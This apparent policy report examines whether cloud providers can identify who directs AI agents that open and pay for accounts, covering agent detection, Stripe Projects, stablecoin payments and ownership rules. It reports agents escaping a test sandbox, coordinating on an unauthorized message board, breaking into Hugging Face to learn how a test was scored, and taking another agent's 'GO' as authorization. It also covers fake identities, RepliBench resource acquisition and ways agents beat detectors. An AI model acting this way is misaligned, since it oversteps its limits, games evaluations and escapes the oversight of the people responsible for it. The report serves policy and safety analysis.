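In 2026, researchers tested several ways of detecting AI agents, mostly on websites. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test site and had seven AI browsing agents and 56 students book flights, shop and post in a forum. Each agent made 1,000 visits. The agents typed, scrolled and moved the mouse differently from the students. Some, for example, pasted whole passages at once or jumped straight to a button without moving the pointer across the page. Their detector caught all seven agents, whereas a commercial one from Cloudflare caught only one.

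Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) also included scripts in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* They found that a detector built to sort visitors into humans and bots can do badly with agents because it has no category for them. Three such detectors classified 39.1, 34.5 and 30.0 percent of agent sessions as human, though a fourth caught every agent. When the researchers added a third category for agents, their detectors missed none, even when the agents replayed recordings of real people's mouse movements.

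The detectors relied on a trace left by the program that controlled the browser, rather than on the rhythm of long pauses for thought and short bursts of action that the researchers had expected agents to show. The program doesn't produce the stream of small movements that a physical mouse does. An agent that used different software might not leave that trace.

The perfect score also warrants some caution because all the agent sessions came from one AI model, Claude, and the bot data was synthetic. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, while the agents filled in forms and read pages. Some of the difference between humans and agents may come from these different tasks.

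A cloud provider could use these methods on its sign-up page by recording how the Singapore agent types and clicks as it fills in the web form. But the agent can do almost everything afterwards by sending commands with an access key, which involves no mouse movements. A founder could also fill in the form and then hand the account over to the agent.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) tests a detector that looks for unauthorized agents on a company's own computers. With administrator access, it found 11 of 12 agents and raised no false alarms on harmless programs. It missed one that ran only briefly, because the computer's records showed that a Python program had run but not that it was an agent. The detector has to examine the computer from the inside, which a cloud provider usually can't do with a customer's server. It also wouldn't help if the agent ran elsewhere.

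Researchers also study the logs of cloud accounts, but with a different aim. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (2026) cites several studies that use Amazon's account logs to look for unusual activity or for insiders misusing their access. The paper uses the logs to help analysts decide which changes to an account's permissions to examine first.

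None of these studies tested whether a provider can tell an agent from a person or a script by how it administers a cloud account. The good results from websites don't apply here, because most of the clues come from the mouse and keyboard. An agent might still leave a pattern in the logs, such as reading an error message and trying a different fix where a script would repeat the same command. A careful engineer would do the same, so someone would have to measure how often the two look alike. Until then, a provider that wants to know which accounts agents run would do better to ask, and to give agents with credentials a reason to disclose that they are agents.

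### Finding a name after an attack

Supporters of identity checks usually reply that monitoring can reveal an attack without revealing who is responsible. If the provider noticed the traffic to the hospital, it could shut down the servers within minutes, but the attacker could then open another account, and investigators would have nobody to question. The U.S. Department of Commerce defended the proposal by arguing that authorities find it hard to trace and prevent attacks without evidence of who carried them out.

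The draft rule lists helping law enforcement get records and preventing attacks as separate aims. Most of the critics' evidence concerns prevention. They may be right that a determined attacker would get past an identity check, but investigators could still use the files on less careful attackers and on companies, like the Singapore one, that intended no attack. Heim and colleagues likewise treat keeping records and checking customers' activities as separate jobs, and value records partly because they help establish responsibility after an incident.

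The critics can fairly answer that a false name on file is no better than none, and may lead investigators to an innocent person. They can also answer that an exempt provider would still have payment details and access logs, and that Commerce would take its cooperation with investigators into account. The payment details would help much less if the card was prepaid or stolen.

Monitoring also works better when the provider knows whom to call. The draft suggests contacting the customer as one response to a Red Flag. This is often the most sensible response, because the customer can explain whether forty new servers are for a product launch or were started by an intruder. For an account like the Singapore company's, the provider would need a founder's own phone number, not just the mailbox that the agent reads.

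## Can an agent open and pay for a cloud account without a person?

The Singapore company's agent opened its account before either founder had seen the provider's website. If this can happen in practice, the provider may take on a customer without dealing with any human. Otherwise, a human will go through an identity check at least once, and the provider can get a founder's own telephone number then.

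As of December 2026, whether an agent can open and pay for a cloud account depends mostly on what a person has done beforehand. An agent with a company card, a mailbox and a telephone number can probably get through sign-up at a large provider. Several smaller providers now invite agents to open accounts for a user who has already signed in elsewhere. An agent that starts with nothing has a much harder time, mainly because it has no money.

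### What sign-up requires

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, asks a new customer for an email address, contact information, a valid payment method and a telephone number. The customer has to accept AWS's terms and enter a code received by telephone, and may have to solve a CAPTCHA. On its European Sovereign Cloud, a separate service, AWS won't let an applicant past the payment page without a valid payment method. The standard steps outside India don't include an identity document, though customers in India may face further verification.

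Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, asks for much more in some cases, such as when a user wants certain capabilities. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the user needs a physical government photo ID and a device with a camera, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept scans, photocopies or digital IDs. A Claude account gives access to an AI service, not cloud infrastructure, so these checks are an example of what a cloud provider could require.

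| Step | Who asks for it | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | AWS | A mailbox, which software can read |
| Contact and billing details | AWS | Facts about the company |
| Acceptance of terms | AWS | A company or person that the terms can bind |
| Payment method | AWS | Usually a relationship with a bank or card company |
| Code received by telephone | AWS | Access to a telephone line |
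| CAPTCHA | AWS, in some cases | A human, in theory |
| Physical photo ID | Anthropic, in some cases | A government record of a person, and someone to show the document |
| Live selfie | Anthropic, in some cases | A human body |

Only the last two steps clearly need a human body, and AWS's standard sign-up includes neither. The payment step is the next most demanding. A bank had to identify the Singapore company before giving it an account and a card, so somebody at the company must have dealt with the bank, though possibly years ago. The agent only needs the card number, so the payment step doesn't require a founder to deal with the cloud provider.

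If the provider copied Anthropic's check, a founder would need a passport, a camera and a few minutes to complete it. That would be much better evidence that a person was present at sign-up than the passport scans Commerce's proposal would allow, because the agent could upload those itself.

The check identifies a person rather than a company. An intern with a valid passport would pass it, so the provider would still need separate evidence that the intern could act for the company. Whoever took the selfie could also hand the account to the agent right afterward.

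Anthropic's arrangement partly addresses BSA's worry that identity records attract thieves. An outside firm, Persona, holds the ID images and selfies, and Anthropic does not copy them to its own systems. If a cloud provider did the same, thieves who broke into its systems would find less identity data to steal, but Persona would become a more attractive target.

### Accounts that agents can open

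Since 30 April 2026, agents have been able to open accounts with Cloudflare (2026), which sells website hosting, storage and other network services. Cloudflare designed the process with Stripe, a payments company, whose version is called Stripe Projects. If the Singapore company used it, the steps would be as follows:

1. A founder signs in to Stripe and adds a payment method.
2. The agent searches a catalog of services and picks one from Cloudflare.
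3. Stripe confirms the founder's identity to Cloudflare. If the founder's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one. If it already has one, the founder gets a request to grant access.
4. Cloudflare returns a key with which the agent can start using the account.
5. For a paid service, Stripe also sends a payment token, which lets Cloudflare charge the founder without the agent seeing the card number.

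Cloudflare requires a human to accept its terms of service, but no other step needs a person once the founder has set up Stripe. Stripe's documentation, however, lists an option that accepts a provider's terms without prompting anyone. Using that option is consistent with Cloudflare's requirement if the founder chooses it or tells the agent to use it, but Cloudflare probably couldn't tell whether the agent had chosen it unasked. The founder's company would likely be bound anyway, since American law lets software accept terms for whoever uses it, but Cloudflare can't treat the acceptance as proof that a human was present.

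By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with each provider. Stripe's directory now has more than 60 providers, and an agent that reached the default limit at 60 of them would spend $6,000 a month, more than the $5,000 in the founders' credential. A founder who wanted to limit the total would have to divide it among the providers by hand.

The directory is growing quickly. *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, by Stripe's Banna, reported 49 providers in June. Several of them, such as Fly.io and Blaxel, rent out computing. Blaxel relies on Stripe already knowing the user and having a payment method on file, and it advertises that agents can open paid accounts without human intervention after the initial setup. AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud are not in the directory, so an agent can't open an account with them this way.

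Cloudflare learns who the founder is, according to Stripe, and gets a way to charge for the service. It doesn't necessarily learn that an agent placed the order, because people and agents use the same Stripe commands. Stripe seems able to tell them apart to some extent, since Banna reports that agents send 70 percent of one type of request made through Stripe's command-line program. Cloudflare doesn't mention receiving a signal that identifies agents in its description of the process. If Stripe passed one on, providers could flag many agents without detecting them themselves, with little burden on anyone.

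Cloudflare invites any platform with signed-in users to vouch for them as Stripe does, and gives the example of a coding tool that opens Cloudflare accounts for its customers. The identity that Cloudflare receives is then only as reliable as the platform's own sign-in. Although a payments company has strong reasons to know its customers, a coding tool might have only their email addresses.

Stripe is testing a stricter process for such platforms, described in *Integrate the Provisioning API into your platform*, a guide to a private preview in November 2026. The account's owner may have to give a legal name and date of birth and enter an emailed code. The platform must get fresh approval from an authorized user before it adds a payment method, raises a spending limit, or creates, changes or removes a service, and it must record who gave the approval and when. Stripe tells platforms not to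 let a coding agent send these requests directly.

This is close to what a rule on agents might require, except that the platform keeps the approval records and the cloud provider may never see them. The provider can ask for more information about the user. Stripe's guide calls this "verified KYC information", but its example is a verified email address, which is much less than a bank would want.

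### Payments without a card

An agent can also pay from a digital wallet. Most services that support this use stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Under x402, a payment standard from Coinbase, a program sends a request to a server, which replies with a price. The program pays from its wallet and repeats the request with proof of payment. According to Splunk's *The Agent Economy*, the buyer needs no account with the seller, no card and no human approval.

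Coinbase counted more than 169 million of these payments, made by 590,000 buyers, in the first year. Recent payments averaged about 30 cents, enough to rent one of the Singapore company's servers for an hour and a half at 20 cents an hour.

AWS's *Agents that transact* (2026) announced a payment service for agents, with wallets from Coinbase or Stripe. The agent uses the wallet to pay outside sellers for things like data, not to pay its principal's AWS bill. The payments are typically under $1, according to Verdict, and the user must explicitly authorize the agent before it can spend. The Paypers reports that users can fund the wallet by card or with a stablecoin, and that the service is generally available.

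Developers set a spending limit for each session, which is one run of the agent's work. This does not cap monthly spending, so an agent with a $5 limit that ran forty sessions a day could spend $6,000 in thirty days.

A few sellers of computing go further. EQVPS, a small server host, advertises that an agent can register, pay in cryptocurrency and start a server without a human, a card or an identity check. Its advertising doesn't show how many agents have done so without help. Implexa's *x402-compute*, an entry in a directory of tools for agents, describes a service that starts servers at two larger providers, Vultr and DigitalOcean, for agents that pay in stablecoins.

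Vultr and DigitalOcean presumably deal with the service as their customer, not with the agent or its owner. If so, this is the kind of anonymous resale that helped prompt the 2021 order, except that the unknown customer is an agent.

The wallet still needs funding. Banxa, which sells cryptocurrency for ordinary money, says such businesses must identify a human customer and trace the source of funds. An agent therefore can't turn bank money into stablecoins by itself. It can operate inside an account that a person has opened and verified, within limits the person sets.

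Banxa's point applies only to money that comes from a bank. An agent could also receive stablecoins from another wallet, perhaps as payment for work or as the proceeds of a theft. There may be an identified person several transfers back, but the cloud provider would see only the wallet that paid. Commerce's proposal would have the provider record that wallet's address, which investigators could use as a starting point, though it wouldn't give them the owner's name.

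The services differ most in what they require of a person:

| Service | Who is verified | When a person must act | Spending limit | What the seller learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripe Projects, with Cloudflare | The Stripe user | To sign in, add a payment method and accept terms | $100 a month per provider by default | The user's identity according to Stripe, and a payment token |
| Stripe's preview for platforms | The account's owner | Before each change | An amount per provider, which a user approves | Details the provider asks for, such as a verified email address |
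| AWS's agent payments | Whoever funds the wallet, at least if they use a bank card | To fund the wallet and authorize the agent | An amount per session | That the agent has paid |
| x402 from a wallet with money in it | Nobody at the time of payment | Never | The wallet's balance, unless its owner sets less | That the wallet has paid |
| EQVPS | Nobody, by its own description | Never, by its own description | The prepaid balance | The registration and the payment |

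### Tests of agents that acquire resources

All these services depend on a cooperative owner or a funded wallet. Researchers have tested whether AI models could get accounts and money by themselves. RepliBench (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measures skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet. Its tasks include passing a know-your-customer check for a financial service and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

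AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, models did best at obtaining computing power and money, and worse at copying themselves onto the computers and keeping access.

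The tasks were simplified versions of real ones in a controlled setting, so the results don't show that a model could satisfy an actual bank. The 60 percent figure is the overall rate for the 11 tests, not the pass rate for identity checks. Models have become much more capable in the year or more since the tests, so the results are more useful as history than as an estimate of what agents can do now.

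AISI also pointed out that a model would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If an agent had a 60 percent chance at each of three steps (opening an account, funding it and starting a server), it would complete all three only about 22 percent of the time. But an agent can apply to many providers. If the outcomes were independent, it would have about a 91 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. They probably wouldn't be fully independent, because an agent without a usable payment method would fail at every provider.

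More recent evidence comes from an accident during a cybersecurity test in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created several fake identities on GitHub, a site for sharing software, though these were not cloud infrastructure accounts. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also registered accounts at six companies during the tests. Those companies provide internet addressing and connections rather than rented servers, but their business is closer to cloud than GitHub's.

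This is better evidence than RepliBench on whether agents can open accounts, because the services were real and no person had asked for the accounts. But AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards, so it doesn't show how often agents in ordinary use would open accounts unasked. Neither AISI nor iTnews describes an agent paying for an account, and an agent without an owner's help would have the most trouble with payment.

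### Opening, funding and running

Running an account needs a person least of the three steps. AWS explains in its documentation for China how to let an agent manage a customer's cloud resources after a sign-in. The agent's credentials renew automatically every 15 minutes, and the session can last 12 hours without anyone intervening, so an engineer might sign in once each morning. The agent doesn't need a daily sign-in if it uses an ordinary access key that doesn't expire.

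Opening an account used to require a person mainly because someone had to fill in a form. An agent can now do that, and with Stripe Projects there is no form. A provider that wants a human involved has to add a step that requires one, such as a live selfie or a call to a founder.

A person is still usually involved in funding an agent, because most money reaches it through a card, a bank account or a business that converts bank money into stablecoins. The main exception is an agent with stablecoins from other sources, and a provider that accepts such payments can't assume that anyone has checked the owner's identity. Even when a person does provide the funding, they may act only once, long before the agent opens a cloud account. A founder who added a card to Stripe in March might not know which companies the agent was paying in November.

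This best supports the view that identifying the legal customer is enough, because a bank or payments company has still identified somebody behind most accounts that agents open. But the best records may be at Stripe or a card issuer, so investigators who start with the cloud provider may need to make a second request to get the name. A provider could avoid that by collecting the legal customer's details itself when the agent first presents a payment method.

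Much of what supporters of agent credentials want is already in use. Stripe's process connects an owner, a spending limit and a key that an agent can use, and adding a signed statement of the agent's authority would be a fairly small change. The case for credentials also gets stronger as agents open more accounts, because there is no person at the keyboard for the provider to ask whether the company allowed the purchase. But credentials won't help with sellers like EQVPS, which compete by asking customers for less information.

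Monitoring what customers do with their accounts, rather than checking who they are, has mixed results. When a server host has no name or card number on file, monitoring is the only protection left, and it works the same way however the customer paid. But a suspended agent can open another account unless the provider also blocks its payment method. Blocking works fairly well with a company card, which takes time to replace, but badly with stablecoins, because an agent can create a new wallet at any time.

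## Does a verified owner show who directs the account?

The person whose identity was verified may not control the account. Somebody has usually passed an identity check at a bank or payments company before an agent can spend money on a cloud account, and the cloud provider may also have that person's name. But the company on file may be a front for somebody else, or its real owners may have stopped following what the agent does.

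Shell companies are an older way to hide who directs an account. A shell company has no real business, but it can hold a bank account and sign contracts. A buyer can get one online within hours or days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. Its certificate of incorporation is genuine, so it would pass a provider's check that the company exists. Whether an investigator could find the owner depends largely on whether the firm that formed the company asked who was buying it.

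### Asking 3,773 firms for a company

In a field experiment described in *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed firms around the world that set up companies, to test how often the firms asked for identifying information. International standards require these firms to collect enough information to trace each company to its real owner. The researchers argue that the firms, rather than governments, mainly determine whether this happens. Cloud providers would have the same role under Commerce's proposal.

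*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for two rounds of the experiment. In the first, in 2010 and 2011, the team found 3,773 firms through Google, 1,785 of them American, and sent 7,146 emails from invented consultants who wanted to limit their liability, pay less tax and keep their affairs confidential. Each email asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. The researchers randomly varied the consultants' nationalities and some of the wording so that some customers looked riskier than others. They sent about 5,400 emails in the second round, in 2020 and 2021.

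| The firm's response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refused the business | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Wanted an authenticated copy of a photo ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Wanted a copy, but not an authenticated one | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Wanted no identification | 8.7% | 10% |

Of the firms that replied in the first round, 22 percent asked for no identification. About half asked for a copy of a photo ID, usually a passport, and only about half of those wanted it authenticated. A customer would have had to write to about 11 firms in the first round, or about 10 in the second, to get an offer of an untraceable company, and an AI agent could write that many emails in a minute.

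American firms mostly ignored the emails, perhaps because many of them serve only domestic customers. But of the 336 American replies that offered a company in the first round, 274 asked for no identification. Firms in tax havens were much stricter. To find one that asked for no identification, a customer would have had to approach more than 25 of them, compared with about 10 firms in rich OECD countries. Governments had put heavy pressure on tax havens to tighten their laws, so this is some evidence that rules can change what firms do.

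The second round showed no improvement after a decade of new ownership rules. The small decline may not be real, however, because the two rounds used different pools of firms.

Firms in both rounds also paid little attention to how risky the customer looked, though some wording did matter. *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (2014) reports that emails suggesting a terrorism risk got fewer offers of anonymous companies, but that fewer firms followed the identification rules. Both can fall at once because a firm can also refuse or not reply. The firms' inattention to risk is a warning for Commerce, whose proposal relies on each provider to judge its customers' risks and adjust its checks to fit.

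The experiment is weaker evidence of how well cloud providers would carry out their own checks. It recorded what firms said by email that they needed, and some might have asked for more before completing a sale. Many countries don't regulate these firms, whereas an American cloud provider would face inspections and large fines, and its sign-up form would ask every customer for the same things. The provider would therefore be less likely to forget to ask for a passport, but it might still accept a fake one.

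The researchers also tested only whether firms asked for identification, not whether the person identified would control the company. A firm could follow the rules and still record the name of someone the real owner had paid to pose as the owner.

### What a provider could check the names against

Suppose somebody buys an untraceable company and lists two made-up owners when applying for a cloud account. The provider would need an independent record of the company's owners to catch the lie.

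Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, the United States began building a registry of companies' beneficial owners. About 32 million companies were to report their owners to the Treasury's FinCEN bureau. In March 2025, FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025) exempted every company formed in the United States. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), a press release of 11 August, announced a final rule that made the exemption permanent. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 change left only about 20,000 companies still required to report.

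| Cloud customer | Owners it must report to FinCEN |
|---|---|
| American company with American owners | None |
| American company with foreign owners | None |
| Foreign company registered to do business in a US state | Its foreign owners, but not its American ones |
| Foreign company with no US registration | None |

The Singapore company rents its servers over the internet and has not registered in any U.S. state, so it files no federal ownership report. The case in the second row would worry a provider more, because a foreign attacker could buy an American company from a firm that asks no questions and tell the provider that all its owners are American. Neither the provider nor an investigator would find a federal ownership report that contradicted this claim.

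A cloud provider couldn't have searched the database, because Congress restricted access to it. The database was mainly useful to investigators who had a company's name from the provider and wanted to know who was behind it. With so few companies reporting, investigators will depend more on the names in the provider's own file, which the provider has fewer ways to verify.

State records don't fill the gap. At best, company registers traditionally listed the legal owner, who might be a stand-in. New York has an ownership disclosure law, but Sidley's *New York LLC Transparency Act Took Effect January 1, 2026* (2026) explains that the law covers only limited liability companies formed abroad and authorized to do business in the state.

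A public register isn't much help either if nobody checks the entries. Findley and colleagues found that the British register, which relied on owners to declare themselves, listed a "Mr Jesus Christ" living in "Heaven" and a "Mr XXXXXX".

The American rules may change again. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) describes a suit that 20 states and the District of Columbia filed on 27 October. They want the court to strike down the exemptions and stop FinCEN from deleting the reports it holds. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) argues that the exemptions cover 99.9 percent of businesses and deprive the police of data they need to trace dirty money. Treasury says the reports burdened millions of law-abiding owners and that ending them doesn't compromise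 national security.

For now, an American company's bank may have the best record of its owners. Bisanz and colleagues note that banks must still collect owners' names when a company opens an account, although FinCEN has to revise that rule as well. A cloud provider can't see the bank's files, but the bank could confirm the names at the company's request, much as Stripe already vouches for its users to Cloudflare.

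### Agents that belonged to OpenAI

Better ownership records would help against fronts, but they would add nothing when the provider already knows the customer. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents belonged to OpenAI, a company any cloud provider would recognize.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards off. The agents were supposed to work offline and separately, but they found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report on an inquiry for the evaluation nonprofit METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and that 700 of those joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's *The Hugging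 Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes "dangerous actions that no human directed".

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous system of agents had carried out the break-in. Hugging Face had reported the incident to law enforcement but didn't know which AI model the agents used. The next day OpenAI, which didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

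OpenAI made the connection on 20 July while investigating an alert about its own systems. Its staff found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies made the match by comparing technical traces, without using customer records.

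Customer records at the infrastructure companies the agents used would have identified the wrong people. The agents launched part of the attack from Modal, which rents out computing for AI. According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, one of its customers had published an application that let anyone on the internet run code. The agents ran theirs inside it. Modal told Axios that its own platform was not compromised (*OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing*, 2026). Even an accurate customer record from Modal would have given investigators the name of a company that had nothing to do with the attack.

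That name would still have been useful, because the customer could have closed the application and might have had logs showing where the commands came from. The agents also stored files in an account at another company, using credentials that the account's owner had accidentally exposed. That owner could have changed the credentials, but probably couldn't have said who was using them.

OpenAI's research systems ran partly on a public cloud, so the cloud provider would have had OpenAI's name on file. If investigators had traced the traffic to that provider, they could have contacted OpenAI and perhaps saved several days. Once OpenAI made the link, it informed Hugging Face the same day and shut down the test. This is good evidence that providers should identify the legal customer, because that company could stop the agents once somebody had shown it what they were doing.

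But the provider could not have told from OpenAI's name who was directing the agents. According to Wijk and colleagues, one agent became a coordinator and gave hundreds of assignments to other agents, many of whom passed parts of their work on. The investigators examined 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work from the coordinator, directly or through other agents. OpenAI owned all the agents and had people who could switch them off, but those people didn't know enough about what the agents were doing to see that they should.

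The break-in is weaker evidence about how often this happens with ordinary agents. OpenAI had trained the main model to be unusually persistent and given the agents some impossible tasks. In later experiments, it found that the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The agents also took over other people's accounts instead of applying for their own, so the incident doesn't test a sign-up check.

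### A company that stops reviewing its agent's purchases

An owner can also stop directing an account without a break-in. Suppose the Singapore company grows to 150 employees and raises its agent's spending limit to $60,000 a month. Every Monday the agent sends a list of its purchases to the finance team and the engineers. At first an engineer reads the list and asks about anything odd. After a few months the finance team checks only that the total is within budget, and the engineers check only that the clinics' software works. Each team assumes the other is reading the list.

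By the end of the year, the agent is spending $52,000 a month, including $9,000 on servers that nobody at the company can explain. The servers may be harmless leftovers from a test, or the agent may be using them for something the founders would not have approved.

The provider's file has not changed. No one has left the company or broken a rule, so the company has no event to report.

It is also hard to say when the company stopped directing the agent. Arbel and colleagues point out that agents make countless decisions that "no human conceives of, reviews, or ratifies", and that people delegate to agents to avoid this work. A founder who lets the agent choose between two kinds of server is still in charge, but a provider can't tell from a bill when a company has delegated so much that it no longer directs the agent.

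### A regular reply from a named person

If the provider speaks regularly to a named contact at the company, it could ask that person to confirm that somebody is following the agent's work. It shouldn't rely on an emailed reply, because an employee may have told the agent to answer all routine mail from suppliers.

If the company were equally likely to stop reviewing purchases at any point in the year, and a yearly call always revealed it, the provider would find out after six months on average. If each call had only an even chance of revealing it, independently of the others, the average delay would be 18 months with yearly calls and four and a half months with quarterly ones. Frequent calls can therefore make up for a weak test, but only if a later call might reveal what an earlier one missed. A manager who says "yes, all fine" in March without looking will probably say the same in June.

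Findley and colleagues quote a 2019 complaint about anti-money-laundering checks from David Lewis, then the executive secretary of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards. He said that banks' checks too often become "a tick-box process", which people carry out because their supervisors require it. A cloud provider would have a further reason not to question its customers closely, because it earns money from the servers nobody can explain.

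A specific question would work better than a request for confirmation. The provider could ask the named person to pick out last month's largest new purchase and explain what it was for. Someone who had read the agent's lists could answer easily, but so could someone who had asked the agent for a summary just before the call. That would at least make a person look at the purchases once a quarter, though the agent's summary might leave out or misdescribe the servers that mattered.

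The provider could also ask the person to show that they can stop the agent, for instance by pausing its purchases for five minutes. This would reveal if the only employee with the right password had left. It wouldn't show that anyone was paying attention to the agent, since a manager can know how to stop it and never consider doing so.

### Proof of who approved the spending

The provider could also ask for proof that a person approved each large purchase, such as a signed record of the approver's name, the amount and the time, made with a fingerprint on that person's phone. At the Singapore company, such records would show whether anybody had approved the unexplained $9,000 a month. Investigators could then question whoever approved the spending, since that person knew, or should have known, what the agent was buying.

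The records might also show when approval has become automatic. If a manager approved 400 purchases in a quarter, refused none and spent about three seconds on each, the provider could reasonably doubt that he was reading them. The pattern isn't conclusive, because a good agent might make 400 sensible requests. A company that knew providers looked for this pattern could also have its manager wait a minute before approving each request.

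A busy company would be tempted to have a second agent approve the first one's actions. The Hugging Face break-in shows the risk. According to OpenAI, an agent recognized that it shouldn't run code on Hugging Face's systems and held back. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and ran the code. A log of that exchange would have contained a request, a pause and an approval, just like a log of a careful human review. An approval record should therefore state whether the approver was a person or software and, if it was software, who authorized it to approve.

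Software can still be a useful reviewer. When OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on records of the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. OpenAI also found that monitoring the agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, had that monitoring been running on those tests. A company can monitor its own agents this way, but a cloud provider usually can't see their reasoning. The Singapore company might do better with a program that reads every purchase and sends the few strange ones to a founder than with a manager who approves 400 purchases a quarter.

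Someone still has to decide correctly what to do about unusual cases. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research systems. Staff traced it to agents in the same kind of hacking test, which were already using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

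## Which accounts would the checks reach?

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal leaves out most American customers, everyone who rents from a foreign company, and perhaps many foreign customers of the largest American providers. Providers won't check a passport or speak to a named person every quarter for an account that no rule covers. A principal who wants to avoid these checks may not need false papers, because the agent can open an account somewhere they don't apply.

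### The exemption for US persons

The rule doesn't apply to an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, because Order 13984 is about foreign persons. The US Department of Commerce defined a US person as an American citizen or permanent resident, an entity organized under American law, or anyone located in the United States.

The proposal is inconsistent about what the provider must collect first. Under the preamble, providers would collect the same six items of basic data from "all prospective customers" and verify them only for the foreign ones. In the text of the rule, the six items are required only for foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. From everyone else, the provider must get enough information to decide whether they are US persons, and it may choose what to ask for.

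Another paragraph of the rule grants the exemption only if the provider "verifies" that the customer and its owners are US persons, using the same methods as for foreigners. Read literally, this paragraph would require an American company to pass the identity check to be exempt from it.

The text of a rule normally prevails over its preamble, so a provider could probably defend collecting less from Americans. It could also keep less, because the duty to keep records covers only foreign customers and owners. Commerce also asked whether providers should have to delete data on accounts "accessible exclusively by U.S. persons". If an agent on an American account attacked a hospital, investigators might find only the provider's ordinary billing records and logs.

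### A Delaware company run by an agent

Suppose a Delaware company has handed its whole business to an agent. Whether the rule covers its cloud account depends on who owns the company:

| Owners of the Delaware company | Does the rule apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two Americans | No | The company and both owners are US persons |
| Two founders living in Singapore | Yes | Both are foreign beneficial owners |
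| The same founders, living in San Francisco | No, while they stay there | Anyone located in the United States is a US person |
| Six Singapore residents with equal shares | Possibly not | The company may have no beneficial owners |

The company in the last case, like the six-shareholder company in Singapore, has no beneficial owners on the narrow reading of "substantial control". The condition that all its beneficial owners be US persons is then trivially met, so the exemption applies. The Singapore company would at least have its name and address on file. Commerce surely wouldn't intend to exempt a company this way, and counting the directors as beneficial owners would prevent it here too.

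The first case is more important because it is so common. An agent could run the American-owned company with nobody following its work, and the rule would give the provider no reason to ask about it. That makes sense for a rule about foreign attackers but less for one about unsupervised agents, since the owners' nationality doesn't affect whether they read the agent's messages.

A company can also falsely claim the exemption, and the provider would have few records to check the claim against. The draft requires "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a US person but doesn't specify what that involves.

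The exemption could also continue after it should have ended. According to the preamble, the provider would have to verify the account once a foreign beneficial owner joined, or once the customer resold part of it to a foreigner. But the provider's duty to make customers report new owners doesn't apply to exempt accounts. If the two Americans sold their company to a buyer in Jakarta, the provider might never find out, and the agent would go on using the same keys.

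### Resellers and their customers

Under the proposal, an American reseller would count as a provider and need its own identification program, though it could adopt the program of the company whose servers it resells. A foreign reseller would also have to run a program, identifying and verifying its foreign customers just as an American provider would. The American provider whose services it resells would be responsible for making sure that it did.

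The American provider would have to certify each foreign reseller's program every year and give Commerce a copy within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The draft is unclear about whether foreign resellers must also check later that their customers' details are still accurate, because one paragraph includes that duty and two others omit it.

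Suppose an American provider rents servers to a Dutch hosting firm. The Dutch firm rents some of them to an Indian platform for AI agents, and the Singapore company uses the platform.

| Link | Customer | Who would check the customer |
|---|---|---|
| American provider to Dutch host | The Dutch host | The American provider |
| Dutch host to Indian platform | The platform | The Dutch host, if Commerce can still require it |
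| Indian platform to Singapore company | The Singapore company | The platform, if it counts as a reseller |
| Singapore company to its agent | None, because there is no contract | Nobody |

Only the first check has a clear legal basis now that Trump has revoked the order behind the reseller provisions. The American provider also has no contract with the Indian platform. The draft covers providers that "contract with, enable, or otherwise allow" foreign resale, which may be broad enough to include the Indian platform's resale. The provider could also require the Dutch host to impose the same checks on its own resellers.

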